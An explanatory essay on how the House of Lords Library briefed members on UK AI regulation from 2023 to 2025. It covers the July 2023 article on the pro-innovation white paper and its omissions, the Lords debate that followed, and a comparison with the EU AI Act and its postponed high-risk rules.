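# House of Lords Library explainers on UK AI regulation, 2023 to 2025

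## The House of Lords Library and the policy papers it explained

The House of Lords Library is the research and information service of the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its staff answer members' questions and write briefings for them before debates. Between 2023 and 2025 several of those briefings dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), and above all with the government's choice to leave AI to the regulators the country already had and to hold off passing a law about it. Ministers set out that policy, and later revised it, in a run of papers:

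National AI Strategy (September 2021) → consultation paper (July 2022) → white paper (March 2023) → consultation response (February 2024) → *change of government, Conservative to Labour (July 2024)* → AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025)

These papers differ in standing. The strategy was a ten-year plan. A consultation paper presents proposals and asks for comments. A white paper sets out the government's policy proposals, often before any legislation. The white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" also invited comments, for 12 weeks ending on 21 June 2023, and the government responded to them in its February 2024 paper.

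The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) differs from the other papers because the government did not write it, and it is labelled an "independent report". Peter Kyle, the new Labour technology secretary, commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The plan makes 50 recommendations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). What ministers promised to do is set out in the government's separate reply. The ministerial statement *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) records that the plan and the reply were published on the same day, 13 January 2025.

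A non-statutory measure is government policy or guidance that does not have the force of an Act of Parliament. The white paper's five principles for regulators were non-statutory, though the government expected to add a legal duty to have due regard to them later if it proved necessary. Without that duty, a regulator that gave a principle little weight would not be breaking the law for that reason alone.

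### The service and its readers

The Library dates from 1826, when it was a collection of law books. Until the middle of the twentieth century it mainly supported the judicial work of the House, then the country's highest court of appeal. Matthew Purvis (2017), in *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library*, traces its research service to a committee under Lord Eccles, a former minister, which called for one in its March 1977 report. Purvis, who ran the research side at the time of writing, says the whole Library had around 45 staff. In the previous year it had produced over 300 briefings and received close to 1,700 requests for research from individual members.

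Purvis describes the researchers as generalists who sift large amounts of evidence and write to strict deadlines, under the editorial control of the head of the service. The team that wrote the AI pieces has also covered litter on canal towpaths, pancreatic cancer trials and the treaty with Rwanda on asylum seekers. Readers who rely on the AI pieces are therefore relying on the team's skill in finding and organising what other people have said. Purvis also admits that tight deadlines push the staff towards blogs and specialist contacts, though academic work remains important to them.

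Members of the Lords are the intended readers. The general public may read the briefings online but gets no further help with them: according to the House of Lords Library's *Research Briefings* page, authors will discuss the contents with members and their staff and cannot advise anyone else. (The House of Commons has a separate library, which writes for MPs.)

### What impartiality amounts to

The House of Lords Library's disclaimer for its briefings promises "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information". UK Parliament's *Briefing papers*, a catalogue of papers from both libraries, describes them slightly more modestly and more usefully, saying that they "aim to be politically impartial" and contain facts and a range of opinions. Impartiality here means reporting several opinions and attributing each one. A harsh judgement of government policy in a Library article will almost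 always be that of a named committee, campaign group or company.

Members are free to use the Library's material to argue a case. In March 2024 the Library told them, accurately, that a bill on AI regulation would be "a departure from the UK government's current approach". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited this in his speech, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, on a website that republishes the official record. He praised the Library's "excellent" guide and said it "warns us" of this departure, although the Library had not presented it as a warning. He then criticised the government for being timid.

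The second part of the disclaimer may be the more important one for a subject that moves as fast as AI. The Library tries to make each briefing correct on the day of publication but does not undertake to update it afterwards. Its July 2023 article, for instance, still includes the statement that the government has yet to publish an analysis of the responses to the white paper, which was accurate for about seven months.

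### In Focus articles and bill briefings

Nearly all of the Library's writing on AI policy appears in two formats, In Focus articles and bill briefings. An In Focus article is a web page explainer, often timed for a particular debate. The series can cover almost any subject, and in January 2024 alone it included dementia care, bank branch closures and questions that members were about to put to the foreign secretary. A bill briefing explains what a bill contains and what it would change. It is written for the bill's second reading, which is the first general debate on whether the bill is a good idea.

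The Library files bill briefings under the heading "Research Briefing", with the bill number in the title, but its filing is not perfectly consistent. It published its papers for the 2023 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned legislation, as In Focus articles, but listed the equivalent 2024 papers as Research Briefings. The summaries of In Focus articles also regularly call them "briefings", so the word alone doesn't reliably show which type a paper is.

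Length does not distinguish the formats either. A recent In Focus article, the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026), has three short sections, footnotes, a named author and an estimated reading time of five minutes. The July 2023 article on AI has five numbered parts, most with several subsections, and takes many times as long to read.

Some of the bills concerned are private members' bills, which are introduced by members who are not ministers. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced one, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, on 22 November 2023. A week later, Brown (2023) noted in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* that most such bills fail but that members often introduce them to raise a concern. The Library still briefs on these bills because they take up time in the chamber.

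### How the debate sets the date

The Library says it publishes on every major item of business in the House, so the timing of its explainers depends much more on the parliamentary timetable than on the government's publishing schedule. The clearest example is the May 2022 article on a report by the Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords select committees. The committee had followed up a 2018 inquiry, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, to see what the government had done about its recommendations. According to Parliament's announcement, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the main findings were that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better and that it was time to move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to building them into actual systems.

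The report came out on 18 December 2020, but the House did not debate it until 25 May 2022, on a motion from Lord Clement-Jones "to take note" of it (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Such a motion lets members discuss a subject without deciding anything. The Library's article, *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK* (2022), is dated 17 May, eight days before the debate.

The National AI Strategy had appeared by then, and the article's summary opens by quoting the strategy on AI's power to "rewrite the rules of entire industries" and the UK's ambition to be an "AI superpower". Members preparing for the debate could therefore compare a critical report from 2020 with a confident strategy from 2021.

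The next long article followed the same pattern. The white paper appeared in March 2023, and the Library published its full account of it on 18 July, six days before a debate secured by Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher (a member of no party). The House of Lords Library (2023) prints his motion at the top of the article. The motion was for the House to take note of the development of advanced AI, the "associated risks", and possible approaches to regulation in the UK and internationally. The article's headings match the motion almost phrase by phrase, covering development, with benefits and risks, then calls for faster regulation, the UK's proposals, and other countries. The white paper is included because the motion mentions regulation, and it takes up one part of the article.

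The July article refers readers to the May 2022 article for anything before 2023. Together the two cover most of the policy history, but neither discusses the July 2022 consultation paper in detail. The paper was published after the first article, and the second gives it only a few sentences before turning to the white paper.

The table lists the Library's pieces on AI from these years, with the business that each one preceded.

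| Published | Title | Format | Business in the House | Days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2022 | Artificial intelligence policy in the UK: Liaison Committee report | Article | Debate, 25 May 2022 | 8 |
| 18 July 2023 | Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation | In Focus | Debate, 24 July 2023 | 6 |
| 12 and 24 October 2023 | Current Affairs Digest: Science, parts 1 and 2 (AI in drug discovery and diagnostics) | Digest | None | – |
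| 1 November 2023 | King's Speech 2023: Science, innovation and technology | In Focus | King's Speech, 7 November 2023 | 6 |
| 20 November 2023 | Educational technology: Digital innovation and AI in schools | In Focus | Forthcoming debate | – |
| 18 March 2024 | Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill: HL Bill 11 | Bill briefing | Second reading, 22 March 2024 | 4 |
| Spring 2024 | AI in Weapon Systems Committee report: Proceed with caution | In Focus | Committee report | – |
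| 4 December 2024 | Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill: HL Bill 27 | Bill briefing | Second reading, 13 December 2024 | 9 |
| 2025 | AI and creative technology scaleups: Communications and Digital Committee report | In Focus | Committee report | – |

The dates for late 2023 come from the House of Lords Library's *Science & Environment* listing, and the dates for the two bill briefings come from UK Parliament's bill records. Where both dates are known, the briefing came out four to nine days before the debate. That is enough time for a member to read it and draft a speech, but little time for outside experts to find a mistake and get it corrected.

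The House of Lords Library's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025) probably belongs with these too. A notice from IFACCA, the international federation of arts councils, dates it to 27 January 2025, three days before the Lords held a short debate on the government's copyright proposals and their effect on the creative industries.

### Briefings and select committee reports

Library briefings are easy to confuse with reports from House of Lords select committees, because both come from the same building and often concern the same policy. A select committee is a group of members who take evidence on a subject, reach conclusions and recommend what the government should do. The Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 7 July 2023, eleven days before the Library's article. It published *Large language models and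 generative AI* (2024) on 2 February 2024.

Parliament's record of that report lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the "answering department", and the government responded on 2 May. According to Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, the committee criticised the government for a disproportionate emphasis on AI safety and warned of missed opportunities. A Library author could report such criticism but not make it, and departments do not have to reply to the Library.

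Many of the Library's In Focus articles summarise committee reports. The phrase "Proceed with caution" in the title of the 2024 article on AI weapons is the committee's advice to ministers. The Library adds the government's response. Ministers had committed to meaningful human control over military AI but had declined to adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The missing piece on the action plan

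No Library article or briefing devoted to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 can be confirmed, though one may exist. A gap is plausible because the plan reached the House as a ministerial statement, so researchers had no bill to explain and no motion scheduled weeks ahead to prepare for. The statement was delivered in the Commons on Monday 13 January and repeated in the Lords on Thursday 16 January (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Library's 2025 article on AI scaleups covers a related subject, the worry that British start-ups sell out or move abroad before they grow large, but its starting point was a committee report of February 2025 and the government's response to that report.

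## The July 2023 article on AI development, risks and regulation

James Tobin's House of Lords Library article for Lord Ravensdale's debate begins by defining its terms. It broadly describes AI as computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech, making decisions or translating, though there is no generally agreed definition. Narrow AI does one specific task and cannot switch to another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take on any intellectual task that a human can, but nobody had achieved it by July 2023. Machine learning is a way of building narrow AI in which a system improves from examples instead of following explicit instructions. Deep learning is a type of machine learning inspired by the structure of the brain. Foundation models use deep learning to learn from very large datasets, and people can adapt them to many tasks.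 The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT are a kind of foundation model.

Most of these definitions come from the House of Commons Library, which had drawn on research from Stanford University. The article also prints ChatGPT's answer to the question in a box, with a warning that such systems sometimes "hallucinate", or give false information. Tobin mentions a test of AGI from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, which is whether a system could learn the jobs people ordinarily do, from library assistant to roofer. AI has since moved some way towards this in desk work. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its model scored 41.3% on an index of real freelance projects, which measures how often the work is at least as good as a professional's.

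### Companies and jobs

The figures for the size of the industry come from a government study, which found 3,170 AI companies working in the UK in 2022, with £10.6bn in revenue from AI and just over 50,000 people in AI roles. The companies had raised £18.8bn from private investors since 2016. The count is generous because it includes "diversified" companies, for which AI was one part of a wider business. The House of Lords Library notes that these made up two in five of the companies and brought in about half of the revenue. Micro-businesses, with fewer than ten staff, made up 60% of all the companies. Ministers cited the number of small firms when arguing for light regulation, since a start-up often cannot afford both to comply with complicated rules and to build a product.

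The main source on jobs is a 2021 report that the government commissioned from the consultancy PwC. PwC estimated that around 7% of existing UK jobs could face a high probability (above 70%) of automation over five years, rising to about 18% after ten years and just under 30% after twenty. The 7% is the share of jobs at serious risk, not a forecast of unemployment by 2026. PwC expected the heaviest losses over 20 years in manufacturing, gains in health and social work, and a broadly neutral effect on total employment in the long run.

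PwC thought that lower-paid clerical and process work was most at risk. The Library contrasts this with an analysis that OpenAI published in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, which found that higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to LLMs. Jobs that depend on programming and writing were more exposed, and jobs that depend on science and critical thinking were less exposed. The comparison is fair but limited, because the two studies measure different things. A job counts as exposed if an LLM could affect its tasks, even if only by making the worker faster. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) has since found a gap by age, with employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

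The article is less careful with productivity estimates. It repeats Deloitte's projection of a 25% rise in UK labour productivity by 2035, and McKinsey's projection that generative AI could add $2.6tn to $4.4tn a year to the world economy, but doesn't explain how either consultancy reached its figures.

### Copyright and the call for a pause

The House of Lords Library used the creative industries as a case study. The Communications and Digital Committee had reported on them in January 2023. The dispute was over text and data mining, in which software copies large numbers of works to find patterns in them. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office had proposed a new copyright exception that would allow this for any purpose. The committee called the plan "misguided", wanted it paused immediately and asked for an assessment of the harm to creative businesses. Ministers then dropped it and promised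 a code of practice by the summer of 2023. The article sets out the Creators' Rights Alliance's demands at some length, including a ban on mining without consent, but quotes no AI developer in reply.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), puts the balance between content producers and AI developers outside the scope of its framework, along with access to data and computing power. The Library does not mention this, so readers could easily assume that the white paper dealt with this dispute.

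The article next describes a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 experts, researchers and backers called for a pause of at least six months in creating "giant" AIs. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and engineers from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that coordinated the letter, also published seven policy recommendations, starting with compulsory third-party audits of some AI systems and regulated access to computing power.

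BCS, the chartered institute for IT, replied that a pause would be "asymmetrical", because bad actors would ignore it and get ahead. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, doubted that every country and company would obey when they could gain so much by cheating. This objection is about enforcement and does not address the signatories' account of the danger. BCS did, however, ask for independent audits, clear labelling and professional registration for people who build AI. BCS and the Future of Life Institute agreed at least on audits, although the article presents them as opposing sides.

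### The white paper as the Library presented it

Before the proposals, the House of Lords Library sets out where the government thought existing law might fall short:

- Equality and data protection law already cover discrimination by AI systems, but AI can increase the risk of bias.
- Product safety law applies to some goods with AI inside them, such as toys and medical devices, but AI may bring substantial new risks that the rules do not address.
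- Consumer law may not give the right protection for products and services that include AI, and it is unclear how far tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would fill the gap.

Ministers also accepted that some risks span several regulators' remits or fall in the gaps between them. The Library took this passage almost word for word from a box in the white paper, so members could read the government's admissions in full.

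The framework is based on five principles, which the article names but does not define. The names could be read in many ways, so this table gives definitions condensed from those of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Systems work safely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible keep identifying and managing the risks |
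| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can learn when and why an organisation is using AI, and can understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk |
| Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes |
| Accountability and governance | Someone oversees the supply and use of each system, with clear lines of responsibility |
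| Contestability and redress | Where appropriate, people can challenge a decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm |

Existing regulators would apply these principles within their own fields, using their current powers. The government would not legislate at first, because "rigid and onerous" requirements might hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. It would introduce the duty to have due regard to the principles after an initial period, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

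The government would initially run central functions to support the framework. Officials would monitor how it was working, assess risks across the economy and watch for new ones. They would also support "sandboxes" (schemes in which regulators help firms test new products or bring them to market), educate businesses and the public, and keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries. The government would not create a new AI regulator.

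All of this is accurate, and it follows the white paper's executive summary nearly paragraph by paragraph. Most of what the article leaves out is in the longer chapters after that summary.

### Omissions from the summary

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI by two characteristics. AI is *adaptive* because it infers patterns that people often cannot discern in the data, which makes its results hard to explain. It is *autonomous* because some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The government treated AI as a distinct regulatory problem because of these characteristics. The article does not mention them, although its whole first part is about definitions.

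The article also omits the white paper's examples of context-based regulation. Officials would not call all AI in critical infrastructure high-risk, because some of it is only used to find superficial scratches on machinery. A chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis.

The article's most serious omission is the white paper's discussion of LLMs, since ChatGPT was a large part of why members wanted a debate. In the white paper's section on foundation models, the department said that LLMs were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that specific regulatory action on them would be "premature". It also suggested a possible legal requirement to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Members who relied on the article would have known that the Future of Life Institute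 wanted controls on computing power, but not that the government had itself raised a much milder version of the idea.

People harmed by AI might also have expected too much from the fifth principle. The Library does not report that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said its approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage", or that the department thought it too soon to decide who in the supply chain should be liable when something goes wrong.

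The article also doesn't report that some regulators had told the government they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. Their concern makes the later duty look much more necessary than the article suggests. The department's research had also found possible gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity at many regulators. The full chapter on central functions includes a seventh function, which is to help regulators apply the principles consistently by providing central guidance and looking for gaps in their powers and skills. The executive summary leaves this function out, so the Library's list of six does too.

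The government had said it would legislate for a duty after the initial period "and when parliamentary time allows". The article omits the quoted words, a familiar phrase that commits ministers to no date. It also omits the dates given in the white paper. The response to the consultation was due within six months of publication, by the end of September 2023. The first monitoring report, which was to consider whether legislation was needed, would come after at least a year.

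In its comparison with the EU, the House of Lords Library attributes to the white paper a passage criticising the EU's "relatively fixed definition" of AI. This appears to be an error, because the passage is not in the white paper's main text.

### The article's sources and the missing critics

The evidence for the risks of AI is thinner than the evidence on jobs. The House of Lords Library took its main list of 15 risks from an article on the Forbes website by Bernard Marr, a futurist. The list runs from a lack of transparency to existential risk, without ranking the risks or estimating how likely they are. It gives loss of human connection about as much space as existential risk. The white paper, which Tobin already had, contains a better assessment of risks. It describes existential risk from AGI as "high impact but low probability", a judgement that members could have questioned, and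 gives worked examples, such as a lending tool that learns from biased data and offers people different terms according to race.

The article's account of the white paper has the opposite weakness, because nearly every sentence comes from the government. The only outside sources nearby are newspaper reports about the end of an advisory council and a "change of tone" from ministers towards talking about risk.

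Criticism was available well before 18 July. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, responded to the consultation on 11 April. Ropes & Gray's *UK Information Commissioner responds to Government's AI White Paper* (2023) reports that the ICO welcomed central coordination but observed that regulators would be responsible for producing guidance. Privacy Laws & Business' *AI White Paper proposes joint regulatory guidance* adds that the ICO wanted the government to clarify who would issue guidance and advice, the function missing from the Library's list.

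On 26 May, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) published a longer assessment, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. They saw advantages in leaving AI to sector regulators, who could respond to particular uses without waiting for legislation, and gave police guidance on live facial recognition as an example. But they argued that the government was increasingly promoting innovation by weakening checks, and that this would undermine the approach, especially for general-purpose systems that cut across sectors. They found the central functions promising "on paper" but short on detail about resources and structure. They thought the policy, if left uncorrected, risked making the UK a "reluctant follower" in AI governance.

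Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, noted critical first reactions from the Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society while the consultation was still open. In their submission to the consultation, academics at the University of Bristol found "quite a few shortcomings and pitfalls". The Library's article includes none of these criticisms. The nearest it comes is a call by Tony Blair and William Hague for regulation that "goes well beyond existing proposals". This is a real failing for a service that aims to report a range of opinions, because a summary that quotes only the people who made a policy tends to favour it, even when the tone is neutral.

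The most detailed critique, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), came out on the same day as the article, so the Library could not have used it. It made 18 recommendations and found "significant gaps" in coverage, including recruitment, parts of policing and retail. The institute supported a legal duty but thought a duty only to "have regard" to the principles would be weak, since a regulator could meet it by simply stating that it had considered them. It also wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament.

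### The debate of 24 July

Twenty-eight members spoke, including the minister, according to the official record republished by Parallel Parliament (2023). Lord Bassam, for Labour, cited the Library's briefing, and others seem to have used it without saying so. Lord Bilimoria, a crossbencher, listed the first 14 of Marr's 15 risks in Marr's order, then turned to existential risk. He quoted PwC's 7% without mentioning the five-year period or the 30% after twenty years. Lord St John of Bletso told the House that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". Those are the exact words of the ChatGPT answer in the Library's box, so he appears to have presented a chatbot's sentence to Parliament as his own opinion. He also described a neutral long-term effect on jobs as "generally accepted", whereas PwC had called it the most plausible assumption.

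Members also used other sources. Lord Browne of Ladyton mentioned briefings about the use of AI in policing and in pursuing alleged benefit fraud, and Baroness Primarolo drew on the Trades Union Congress for workers' experience of digital monitoring. Lord Fairfax of Cameron cited a recent public statement, not mentioned in the article, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. Few members were persuaded by the case for a pause. Lord Skidelsky thought the Future of Life Institute's proposals sensible but very difficult, because no state would stop work that promised it a military advantage.

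Opinions on the white paper varied widely. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, thought the government had the balance right. Lord Ravensdale called its approach "pretty sensible" but said events had made it partly out of date, and asked ministers to at least put the five principles into law soon. Lord Harries of Pentregarth found the plans for monitoring AI too vague and wanted a central body to watch for new developments and raise ethical concerns. Lord Clement-Jones, the harshest critic, agreed with much of the government's diagnosis but said its remedy amounted to "toothless exhortation" by regulators, and to no regulation at all where no regulator existed.

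Viscount Camrose replied for the government, as Parallel Parliament records. He told Lord Harries that officials were speeding up work on the central functions, including horizon scanning, which would also cover existential risks. He cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 25% of organisations expected AI to cause job losses and 50% expected it to create job growth, and accepted there would be disruption. He was clearest on copyright, saying that copying works to extract data from them infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception permits it. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest had asked him to rule out any new exception, but he did not.

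He did not take up Lord Ravensdale's request to put the principles into law either. He said the white paper was "a first step" and the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed". The government considered a duty again in its February 2024 response. Lord Ravensdale closed by hoping for an AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech. The speech did not include one, but Lord Holmes later introduced a private member's bill. He had asked in his July speech whether large companies should have an AI officer on the board.

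## How the Library compared the UK approach with the EU AI Act

The last part of the July 2023 article covers AI regulation abroad, as Lord Ravensdale's motion required. The European Commission, which proposes EU law, wanted "horizontal" regulation, in which one law sets rules for AI across all sectors. The UK had chosen context-based regulation by its existing regulators.

The two approaches have more in common than these labels suggest, because neither treats all AI alike. Under the draft AI Act, which the Commission published in April 2021, a system's obligations depend on its risk to people's safety and rights, and so mostly on what people use it for. The approaches differ in that EU legislators list the dangerous uses in advance, while each UK regulator judges the uses in its own field and can change its mind without waiting for a new law.

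### Four levels of risk

The House of Lords Library took its account of the four levels from the Commission's own explanation.

| Level | Rule in the draft | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned | Social scoring by governments; talking toys that encourage dangerous behaviour |
| High | Allowed, subject to strict obligations | Exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software, credit scoring |
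| Limited | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine | Chatbots |
| Minimal | Free use | Video games, spam filters |

Most AI systems in the EU were in the lowest-risk category, and the Act's main requirements applied to high-risk systems. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer would have to assess and reduce its risks, use good datasets to limit discriminatory results, and write documentation that let the authorities judge whether the system complied. The system would have to keep logs so that people could trace its results. It would also need to come with clear information for users, be subject to human oversight, and be highly robust, secure and accurate.

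ChatGPT was hard to classify under this scheme because it has no single purpose. The article covers the problem well, using reporting by Politico. In February 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading on the Act, proposed to treat as high-risk any AI that wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute thought the proposal was too narrow because other general-purpose systems were also risky.

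In May 2023 MEPs backed separate duties for developers of foundation models. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the models not to generate illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. MEPs also classed social media recommender systems and systems for influencing voters as high-risk.

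The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had each adopted its own version of the draft to negotiate from, although the article says they had "amended" it. None of these changes was settled. Still, the EU had a proposal on foundation models by July 2023, when UK ministers considered specific action premature.

### The objection to a fixed definition

The article attributes the criticism of the EU's definition of AI to the white paper, but it comes from a consultation paper from the previous summer, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The department argued that the EU had based its law on the single market's product safety rules and had therefore set out a "relatively fixed definition". This could help to harmonise rules across many countries, but the department thought the definition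 did not cover the full range of AI's uses and worried that the "lack of granularity could hinder innovation".

The department also rejected the opposite course of having no definition. Without one, businesses and the public would not know what the rules covered, and the courts might end up deciding, perhaps differently in each sector. It preferred to name AI's core characteristics and let regulators write more detailed definitions.

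By March 2023 the argument had changed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the white paper that it did not need "rigid legal definitions", because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies. This is the better argument, because a policy that asks regulators to consider principles can manage without the clear boundary that a law imposing duties needs. The complaint about granularity is weaker, because the EU's definition decides only whether the Act covers a system, and a spam filter that is covered has no high-risk obligations to meet.

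According to the white paper's annex on the 2022 consultation, several respondents wanted central government to say what counted as "unacceptable risk". Officials replied that there was a trade-off between the certainty of a single definition and risk framework and the agility that comes from sector expertise. The Library's article does not mention this trade-off, although it is central to the comparison between the UK and EU approaches.

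The UK and the EU now disagree little over how to define AI. The EU's draft Act listed particular programming techniques, but the final Act describes a machine-based system that infers how to produce its outputs, works with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The UK had also defined AI by its autonomy and adaptivity.

### The United States, and the advice from Blair and Hague

The House of Lords Library bases its account of the United States on one April 2023 article by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Engler described federal policy as risk-based, sector-specific and spread across many agencies, with uneven results that White House guidance had not fixed. The US government had also invested in a risk management framework, tests of facial recognition software and research. Engler thought the US and EU agreed on principles but were heading for "significant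 misalignment" on many specific uses. Much of his description would also fit the UK, though he did not make that connection in the article.

It then turns to a joint report of 13 June 2023 by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. They disliked both the EU and US models. They cited an open-source AI group's warning that a "one-size-fits-all" EU law would entrench large firms. Their fear about the US model was that a government unwilling to build its own expertise would come to depend on industry's. The US had spent $42bn in today's money on NASA in one year of the space race, compared with $1.73bn on non-defence AI research and development in 2022. The comparison is uneven because it excludes military AI research.

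Blair and Hague wanted the UK to diverge from EU regulation but let British companies volunteer to have their models assessed against EU standards so that they could export. They proposed that the UK broadly align with American standards in the near term while building a coalition of countries around "Sentinel", a proposed national laboratory for researching and testing safe AI. In the medium term, they wanted the UK to set up an AI regulator that worked closely with the laboratory.

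The article does not address a difficulty with each step. A company selling in the EU has to comply with EU law anyway, so a British assessment would save it work only if the EU authorities accepted the result. Aligning with the US is hard if, as Engler had just explained, it has no consistent federal approach. Blair and Hague also wanted a lightly regulated industry together with a new institution that ministers had ruled out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had rejected a new cross-sector regulator, saying it would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

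### The final Act and its delayed rules

The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Legislators kept the four levels. They also kept CV-sorting software and systems for influencing voters on the high-risk list, but dropped recommender systems. The biggest addition was a set of duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly what the Library called foundation models. All these developers must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

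The EU has since changed the law again. The Council of the European Union gave the amendments final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in July. The table shows the position in early December 2026, using dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

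| Rules | Start date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Apply; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, including for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
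| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone systems whose rules have been delayed, so the strict obligations that take up most of the Library's account of the Act do not yet apply.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules mainly because it lacked technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish theirs by August 2025, but they could not. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act needs. The delay only partly supports the UK government's warning about legislating too early, because the EU kept the high-risk rules and added a new ban when it postponed them.

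The European Union has now amended the AI Act to narrow the term "safety component", one of the tests for high-risk AI, because the old wording risked covering too many systems. The new wording excludes systems that deal only with convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control. It would probably exclude the white paper's example of AI that looks for scratches on machinery.

### A CV-sorting tool under both systems

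The Library's article gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI in the EU. The British laws that cover the same software appear in an earlier part, but the article never connects the two. Suppose an employer's program has learned from past hiring decisions to give low scores to people with career gaps. Women are more likely to have such gaps, so the program rejects more of them.

In the EU, from December 2027, the developer must carry out the main check before the program goes on sale. For recruitment tools, the Act requires an internal assessment against the high-risk obligations, with no outside inspector, and then registration in an EU database. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system. A woman rejected by the system can ask for an explanation of its part in the decision and complain to the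 national authority. The Act does not provide compensation, so she has to rely on her country's equality law for that. The Library mentioned that the EU was also working on civil liability rules for AI, but the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

In Great Britain nobody has to approve the program before sale. The employer should normally assess the data protection risks before using it, but rarely has to show the assessment to a regulator first. Most outside scrutiny comes afterwards, from two regulators. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport pointed out in 2022 that the ICO could fine those who broke data protection law, whereas the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not issue fines for breaches of equality law, though it could pursue damages in judicial review.

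The rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010 in an employment tribunal, which can award compensation. She can also complain to the ICO and, if software alone made the decision, ask for a person to review it. Her main problem is evidence, because she may know only that she did not get an interview, and one rejection does not show how the program scores other women.

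The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had considered almost this case in the white paper, using a fictional firm called Good AI Recruitment Limited. It expected the two regulators to work with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate on joint guidance, which could cover what firms should disclose, how they should check their suppliers and test for bias, and how applicants could challenge a result. Such guidance might well make employers more careful, but it would not give the applicant any new rights.

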